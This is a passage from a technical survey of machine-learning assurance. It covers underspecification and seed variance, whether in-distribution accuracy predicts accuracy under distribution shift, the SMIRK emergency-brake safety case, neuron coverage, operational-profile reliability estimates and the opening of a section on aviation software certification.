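A training pipeline is the full procedure that produces a model, including the network's design, the training data, the training algorithm and the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance. In the statistical view, this means that many functions f have a true risk R(f) close to the lowest the pipeline can reach. These functions make errors about equally often on inputs from P, but they can give different outputs for inputs that P rarely or never produces. The pipeline compares models only by average loss, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one it returns.

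Ordinary distribution shift can harm every model from a pipeline in the same way. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model for the training images had to use it. Every good model from that pipeline would lose accuracy in a clinic where nobody had yet marked the skin. An underspecified pipeline might instead produce a model that works in the new clinic or one that has the same test score but fails there. Retrained models from such a pipeline therefore vary in performance, whereas a drop common to all of them suggests that the training data conflict with the intended use.

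### Simple examples of the problem

One of the paper's examples is an epidemic forecast. A standard model divides a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered. With S people susceptible and I infected, the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal that difference and very little else about β and D.

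Suppose that infections grow by about 10% a day. Both β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 fit this rate, since 1.1 − 1/1 = 0.1 and 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1. But the first pair gives a peak of about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second gives about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same equations that they then fitted, so the form of the model was exactly right. The forecast still depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D. Epidemiologists solve this problem with data other than case counts, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

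The paper also analyses a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden units keep random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. As the network and the data set grow, any two random draws of the hidden weights lead to the same error on inputs from the training distribution. Yet for any one network, there is a small, constant change to the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects a network with a different draw. Because this change is chosen to harm one network, the analysis proves that equally good networks can have different weaknesses, but it does not show how often ordinary use would expose them.

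### Retraining image classifiers

Nobody can list all the equally good solutions for a full-size model, so the team sampled them by retraining. They kept the data fixed, changed the random seed or another minor detail, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they ran stress tests suited to each application. They examined how much the stress-test results varied, whether held-out scores predicted the variation, and whether sampling noise could explain it. They changed little except the seed, so the results probably understate how much equally good models can differ.

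For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained (pretrained) on some 300 million other images, and made 30 copies by training it further (fine-tuning it) on ImageNet. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

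| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores for copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, the range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15% to 24.5%. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copy would score highest on images with a given kind of damage. The test set has 50,000 ordinary images, so the 95% confidence interval for a copy's score on them is about ±0.4 points, but that interval cannot be used to estimate the ten-point range on pixelated images.

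The seed still mattered less than the shift itself. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by an average of 56 points, and the seed moved the result by a few points around that average. On ObjectNet, the copies had very similar overall scores but made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

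### Retinas, skin and kidneys

The eye model detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, in photographs from the United States and India. The team fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.007).

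For two of these copies, the team also compared the predicted risk of disease with its actual frequency. The two copies' results were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed risk level could therefore refer different patients depending on the seed.

The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between the models on some skin types than it did overall, but small groups give noisier results. The researchers compared four skin types with random groups of the same size, and only type IV, with 798 images, had a spread that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.03). Four independent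 tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

The kidney model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests and order extra tests for patients they want to watch closely. A model can therefore learn from the blood values or from the timing and choice of tests, which vary between hospitals. The team trained 15 copies, with five seeds for each of three network designs. All scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that is higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms.

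The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and differed more from each other. Two copies that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions in very different numbers of cases, and mostly in different cases. A model trained without the time stamp performed as well as the original on held-out data, so the developers could have removed the dependence on time of day without lowering that performance if someone had required it.

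### Consequences for the two views

The held-out scores in these experiments were sound estimates of performance on the population the test data came from. But a confidence interval on such a score treats the trained model as fixed, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs or the effect of a new camera. More images from the familiar cameras would not help a hospital choose between the ten retinal models.

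To a safety engineer, underspecification is an incomplete requirement. If neither the training data nor the acceptance test includes images from a new camera, the pipeline has no means of selecting a model that can handle them. The remedy is to state the requirement and test for it. This need not reduce ordinary accuracy, since one of the models with equal scores may already meet the requirement.

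D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model with the same design and training method. A manufacturer can test a sample of valves because the production line keeps the rest within known tolerances, but a training pipeline keeps only the score on held-out data within tolerance. Engineers therefore have to test and accept each retrained model separately, just as they would have to repeat the proofs for a retrained ACAS Xu network.

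Stress testing takes a lot of work, because success on one test was usually a poor guide to success on another. A copy that handles blur well may handle altered contrast badly, so each required property needs its own test. A team that keeps the best of 50 copies on a stress test also needs fresh data to estimate that copy's error rate. Averaging the copies' predictions is not guaranteed to remove a fault, because some of the copies may have it.

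### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on familiar data is often an excellent guide to its performance elsewhere, although the Google results might suggest otherwise. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation that stretches both ends of the accuracy scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy on the familiar data explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images, where the shifted data came from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but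 by a predictable amount.

Where such a line holds, the model with the best ordinary test score is also the best choice for the new conditions, and developers can select it without collecting new data. But Miller and colleagues found exceptions, the most serious being Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

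These results are compatible with Google's. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models of almost equal quality. A line fitted to such varied models can predict that a 90% model will beat a 70% model after a shift, but it may still be hard to tell which of two 90% models will do better. The two papers' theoretical examples also make different assumptions. Miller and colleagues prove that a nearly straight line appears for certain simple classifiers if the shift has a random direction, chosen independently of the model. D'Amour and colleagues chose their shift specifically to increase the error of their random network, which tripled. In practice, whether models with similar test scores behave differently depends largely on whether the new conditions disturb a feature that only some of them rely on.

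Larger studies then found that the line was less common than it had seemed. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data sets. Only some pairs produced a clear line. On others, models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data had very different accuracy on shifted data, as underspecification would predict. On some pairs every model failed, and others showed no visible pattern. Even so, higher familiar accuracy never systematically went with lower shifted accuracy. Familiar accuracy was also the best single predictor of shifted accuracy that could be measured on familiar data, though accuracy on another shifted data set was a better predictor.

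Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find reversals on Camelyon17, where models with higher accuracy at the hospitals seen in training often did worse at the new one. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets. The reversals appeared when they varied the length of training and compared only models built on the same pretrained network. When they pooled the networks and kept only one training length, the reversal disappeared from the plot, which may explain why earlier studies missed it.

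Noisy labels are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that labelling errors combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data. In their coloured-digit example, the relationship disappeared when training continued until the models fitted the wrong labels, but held when training stopped earlier.

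A correlation that holds overall can also reverse in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new collection was 0.86. For a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60. An algorithm selected this subset to produce a negative correlation, so it is not a typical group of patients. However, the researchers checked the result on models not used in the search, and random subsets still showed a positive correlation. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest clearly reversed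 subset was only 6% of the test images.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes many of the straight lines to test sets that lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models relying on misleading features. If so, a line on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how models will perform in a hospital where those features do change. Developers with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can partly check whether the line holds there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of models give the same answer, and found that agreement on familiar and shifted data followed a clear line when accuracy did and a weak one otherwise.

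### Large pretrained models

Most current models start from a large pretrained one. Google's early results were mixed on whether this makes copies of a model behave more alike. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its copies varied less only on pixelated images and varied more on altered contrast and ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they differed widely in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be similar, so the seed used in pretraining can affect every product built on that model.

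More recent work confirms that pretraining can help under shift, though not in every field. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that, on shifted images, classifiers fine-tuned from large general-purpose models gave much more trustworthy probabilities than classifiers trained from scratch. For satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a benchmark in which eight specialised pretrained models lost roughly 15% to 20% of their performance on images from new places, periods or sensors, and were no more robust than models pretrained on ordinary photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a pretrained model may also score misleadingly well on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data.

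Training runs can vary widely even when their average score is higher. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a pretrained speech recogniser on 460 hours of clean recordings with six different seeds, starting each run from the same parameters. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on Common Voice.

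The team also measured errors by ethnic group. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and their rates across the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the usual confidence interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. A version with a language model four times as large had a spread of 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. That comparison used only three seeds, and three runs tend to span a narrower range than six. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. Repeating the original 460 hours three times did not help.

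A developer who trains a model only once can mistake variation between seeds for a real improvement. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, an apparent gain of one percentage point from enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples disappeared when the researchers repeated the training with other seeds, even though its confidence interval had excluded zero. The amount of variation also depends on the model. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained models to recognise infrastructure in satellite images, using three seeds each, and the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.029 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. A developer therefore cannot rely on a figure from another model and has to retrain and test the one that will go into use.

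## A safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake

Google's experiments gave developers a reason to write down the properties they need and test every trained model for them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that did this from start to finish. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built SMIRK, an emergency brake that stops a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. They published the complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and about 185 GB of images. SMIRK works only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real vehicle. It therefore provides no direct evidence about real roads, but outsiders can check the whole argument, including the individual counts.

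SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A runtime monitor then compares the contents of the box with the training data, and simple rules check for physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes with full force.

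### The road-vehicle standards and AMLAS

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because of a broken wire or a programming error. Manufacturers must rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm, and then work to the matching assurance level. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed.

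ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind, which come from the limits of the intended function. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, change the design where the risk is unreasonable, and test until the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is small enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, controls on its data and development, and an assurance argument that developers maintain while the vehicles are in use.

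Developers still have to decide what evidence to collect and how much is enough. The SMIRK team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument, which for SMIRK was supported by 34 documents and data sets. If a late stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

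### From a hazard to a numerical target

The team chose an operational design domain with almost ideal conditions, which made it feasible to finish every part of the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and green fields on either side. The sky is clear and the sun is overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

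At a workshop, the engineers identified two hazards for the learned component. It can miss a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This single system requirement covers both hazards. In the requirements stage, the team split it into two requirements for the learned component, which must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away and must reject objects that do not resemble its training data. To make the "only if" condition testable, the team limited false positives to one in a thousand images for objects within 80 metres. Other targets were to find at least 93% of pedestrians within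 80 metres, miss at most 7% within 50 metres, and locate each one to within 50 centimetres. The component also has to work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose.

Paterson and colleagues show how to derive a number like this from an acceptable level of risk. For a self-driving car that must obey stop signs, an engineer can start with how many signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then divide by the number of signs over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the target for a single frame depends on how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely. In their example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

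SMIRK's targets have a weaker basis. The team took the 93% target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted others from earlier research, then checked in simulation that the brake worked with them. Every target therefore has a documented link to a hazard, but this does not show how many injuries a detector with these error rates would lead to.

### Data and training

The simulator's catalogue contained eight human figures: three women and three men in casual or business clothes, a child, and a male construction worker. Scripts ran each figure through the same 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road instead of a person.

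The team split the data by figure, so nobody in the test images had appeared in training. Two men, one woman and the cylinder went into the development data. Another man and woman, with the spheres and cones, went into the developers' own test set. The last woman, the child, the construction worker, the cubes and the pyramids made up the verification set. This is a harder test than a random split, which would have put nearly identical video frames in both the training and test data. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, in 1,848 scenarios, so they are far from independent.

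The choice of pedestrian figures shows the tension between data as a specification and data as a sample. Men make up 39% of Sweden's population, 31% of the pedestrians in accidents and 57% of those killed. The team made 50% of the figures men, roughly following their share of deaths, and added women to reduce a possible bias. This mix suits a specification, because the brake should prevent deaths, but as a sample it does not represent the mix of people a car encounters.

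The team trained YOLOv5s, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and developers set the minimum score for a box to count as a pedestrian. The team chose 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on a held-out part of the development data.

### Verification and the runtime monitor

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model then tested it on the verification set. On its own, the detector failed the requirement the developers had tuned it to meet. Within 80 metres, it produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images, a rate of 0.21%. The rate had already been 0.42% in the developers' own test.

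Unfamiliar shapes caused much of the problem. The only shape in the detector's training data was the cylinder. About 1,000 of the verification images come from the scenarios with cubes and pyramids, and the published counts imply that the detector reported a pedestrian in 456 of them. The simulated landscape contains only what a script puts there, so the detector had seen very few examples of things that are not people. Borg and colleagues note that real road images would contain far more natural variety of this kind.

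The runtime monitor is meant to catch such cases. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, here 1,024, and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from its training images. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. SMIRK never re-evaluates a rejected object.

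The table gives the verification results with and without the monitor. The share of pedestrians found looks low given how few were missed, because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
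| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid, and false positives fell to 23. These were all images of pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones to count as detections. Braking would still be right if the pedestrian were on a collision course, so the false-positive count overstates the risk of ghost braking.

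The monitor also rejected real pedestrians. It removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, or nine new misses for each false positive removed. Whether this makes a car safer depends on how often its radar picks out pedestrians, how often it picks out other objects, and how often drivers brake in time for the pedestrians the system misses.

The new misses were also very unevenly distributed. According to the published counts, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. Each figure followed the same routes and so appears in roughly 30,000 images within 50 metres. The complete component therefore missed the construction worker in 8% to 9% of those images, above the 7% limit that the pooled result satisfies. This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data. Borg and colleagues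 checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the hardest case, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. Checking each figure this way would have revealed the construction worker's high miss rate.

The limit on consecutive misses is uncertain too. The list of requirements allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate with the monitor is 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

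The monitor works badly at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, both outside the operational design domain. But the background obscured the differences between people and simple shapes, so the final version processes only the contents of the box.

### Testing the complete brake

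For the deployment stage, the team installed the component in the simulated car and tested the whole brake. Testing every combination of the chosen starting positions, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures would have taken 2,430 scenarios. The team selected 25, intending every pair of values to occur together in at least one of them. It added 13 scenarios with simple shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

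SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first opportunity every time, including four times for the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. Both count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision.

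The simulator limits what these tests can establish. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, simpler one. In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

### Neuron coverage

Even after a system passes all its planned tests, the team still has to justify its choice of tests. For ordinary software, engineers often use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a statement they never run, so low coverage is a clear sign of inadequate testing.

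Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a similar measure for neural networks, called neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the fraction of the network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

Consider a network with two inputs, the brightness a of the left half of an image and the brightness b of the right half, both from 0 to 1. It has four hidden units:

- Unit 1 computes max(0, a − b).
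- Unit 2 computes max(0, b − a).
- Unit 3 computes max(0, a + b − 1).
- Unit 4 computes max(0, 1 − a − b).

With a threshold of 0, three tests give the following results.

| Test (a, b) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2/4 = 50% |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2/4 = 50% |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 4/4 = 100% |

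The second test resembles the first and adds no coverage, while the third brings coverage to 100%. Yet no test activates units 1 and 4 together, as the input (0.3, 0.1) would. Coverage also depends on the threshold: at 0.5, the same tests cover only unit 1, or 25%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a network could get all three tests wrong and still reach full coverage.

DeepXplore used coverage to guide a search for faults. It ran several networks trained for the same task and altered an input step by step until they disagreed, while also trying to activate units that earlier tests had missed. If two networks disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong, so the search needs no labels. It found thousands of errors, including some where a driving network would have steered into a guard rail. Because the search optimized for disagreement and coverage together, its success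 did not show that coverage itself was useful.

Later studies tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of the search for damaging inputs. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its natural inputs that a network misclassified. They attributed the earlier successes to the search. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified standard attack methods to raise coverage. They found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, images that looked less natural and a narrower range of predicted labels.

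Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) suggest a reason in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A variable in a program has a defined meaning and a statement has a defined purpose, but a single neuron usually has neither, so activating it does not test a particular function of the system.

Coverage still works when engineers apply it to conditions of use. SMIRK's 25 scenarios were meant to cover all pairs of values for distance, speed, angle and appearance. These conditions have clear meanings on the road, so a tester can identify a missing combination and add a test for it. But this coverage gives no failure rate, because common and very rare situations count equally.

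### Reliability from an operational profile

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. A fault-finder wants as many failures as possible, however unlikely the inputs. An assessor wants to know how often the model will fail in use, which depends on the operational profile. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

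λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where λ is the chance that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of failure within that cell.

This is the statistician's true risk R(f), with the operational profile as the distribution of inputs. Bensalem and colleagues point out that it also equals the probability of failure on demand used in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers and statisticians can therefore use the same number, provided the test data represent actual use.

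The detector made 45 errors on 9,000 day images and 55 on 1,000 night images. Suppose its makers also recorded whether it was raining. Their customer expects half of all use to be at night and a tenth to be in rain, but it rains much more often at night.

| Cell | Test images | Errors | Failure chance | Expected share of use | Contribution to λ | Actual share of use | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
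| Day, dry | 8,000 | 32 | 0.4% | 45% | 0.18% | 45% | 0.18% |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% | 5% | 0.07% | 5% | 0.07% |
| Night, dry | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 45% | 1.80% | 35% | 1.40% |
| Night, rain | 100 | 19 | 19.0% | 5% | 0.95% | 15% | 2.85% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 4.5% |

The customer predicted the split between day and night correctly, but a tenth of all use took place on rainy nights instead of the expected dry ones. This shift alone raises the failure rate by half, from 3.0% to 4.5%. In general, if the share of use in each cell is wrong by δᵢ and the cell's failure chance is λᵢ, the estimate is wrong by Σ δᵢλᵢ, which here is 0.10 × (19% − 4%) = 1.5 percentage points. An error in the profile therefore matters more when it moves use between cells with very different failure chances.

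With the expected profile, the 95% confidence interval is still about 2.3% to 3.7%, which excludes the actual rate of 4.5%. With the actual profile, the interval is about 3.3% to 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 100 images of rainy nights. A tester with a limited budget should therefore collect more of those images first.

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells than these. Their method has four steps:

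1. They measure how close together two inputs with different correct answers can be, and make the cells smaller than that distance. All inputs in a cell should then have the same correct answer.
2. They estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. They run the model on random inputs from each cell and record how often it fails. If a cell turns out to contain conflicting labels, they assume the worst and set its failure chance to 1.
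4. They add up the weighted failure chances, and combine the uncertainty in the shares with the uncertainty in the failure chances.

In the paper's introductory example, a model sorts points on a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method divides the square into 62,500 cells and estimates a failure chance of 0.49%, although the model got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong. On a second set of points, with sparse data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error 8.0%. One probable reason for the gap is that, in cells with no labelled points, the method takes the model's most frequent answer as the correct one. It therefore counts the model as reliable in such a cell even if the model gives the same wrong answer throughout.

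The method also assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because developers often balance the classes in their training data or do not yet know how customers will use the product. SMIRK's verification set, for example, gives equal weight to a woman, a child and a construction worker, and only about 0.5% of its images come from scenarios with simple shapes. If such shapes were ten times as common on a real road, the detector without its monitor would produce far more false positives per image.

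Photographs are a further problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few features, estimate the profile from those features, and test only a sample of cells. The result depends on how well the features represent the relevant differences between images.

A failure rate must also be compared with a limit, and to set one the method returns to the engineering view. Experts list the ways the system could deviate from its intended behaviour and trace each hazard back to component failures in a diagram called a fault tree. They can then derive a tolerable failure probability for the learned component from a tolerable accident rate. That accident rate can come from existing systems. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable ones already in use.

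### Performance by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies a similar idea to photographs of real roads, with cells that an engineer can recognise, such as "rainy night". It tests a recent detector, YOLOv12-Large, trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images labelled with the weather and time of day. Across the 10,000 validation images, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its recall, the share of people found, was 65%. Before the monitor's rejections, SMIRK's detector had found more than 99% of pedestrians within 80 metres. The tests are not directly comparable, since BDD100K has no such distance limit, but the gap suggests that SMIRK's high recall depends heavily on its empty simulated road.

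For each situation, CUBICS starts from the assumption that success and failure are equally likely and gives this assumption the weight of two observations. With r people found and s missed, the estimated recall is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |
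| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk, which is based on only 22 people. The 95% range for recall in these conditions is wide, roughly 10% to 44%, and even this range assumes the 22 are independent, although several may appear in the same photograph. The data are enough to indicate a problem but not to measure it precisely. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data there first. In the most extreme case, the only truck in the foggy night images went undetected. A simple count gives a recall of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with high uncertainty.

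CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the result is again 65%, because the weights come from the same images. A manufacturer would need to replace these weights with the frequencies on its customers' roads. The combined figure has about 21 times as much uncertainty as the simple pooled one, because it includes uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

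The method can keep updating its estimates while a detector runs in shadow mode, processing real inputs without controlling the car. If the car's other sensors indicate an 80% chance of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry conditions. Someone still has to establish that the detector missed a person, and errors in identifying the situation distort the results. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day detections to foggy dawns, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved. The effect was greatest where there was little genuine data.

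Narrower situations would describe the detector's performance more accurately, but ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would contain little or no data. Broad situations hide differences, such as whether a pedestrian at night is wearing dark clothing, and count a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away. CUBICS also weights old and new observations equally, so its estimates can go out of date if the detector's performance changes. Its list of situations, like SMIRK's scenarios, contains only conditions that somebody thought to include.

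## European aviation rules for learned components

SMIRK's developers chose their own targets, and no authority had to approve the result. In Europe, a company needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to install a learned component in an airliner. The standards that EASA accepts for aircraft software are based on the assumption that people wrote the software to meet written requirements. Since 2019, EASA and an international standards committee have been working out what should replace that assumption when a component's behaviour comes from data.

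### Why tracing fails for learned weights

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers break a system's requirements down into software requirements, then into details from which programmers write the code, and they record the links in both directions. For example, a reviewer can trace the requirement "sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up" to the line of code that compares the altitude with 500. If a reviewer working back from the code finds a line that traces to no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

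Testing depends on the same links, because engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that the tests never run suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. DO-178C requires stricter coverage as the consequences of failure grow. For moderately serious failures the tests must run every statement, and for the worst they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

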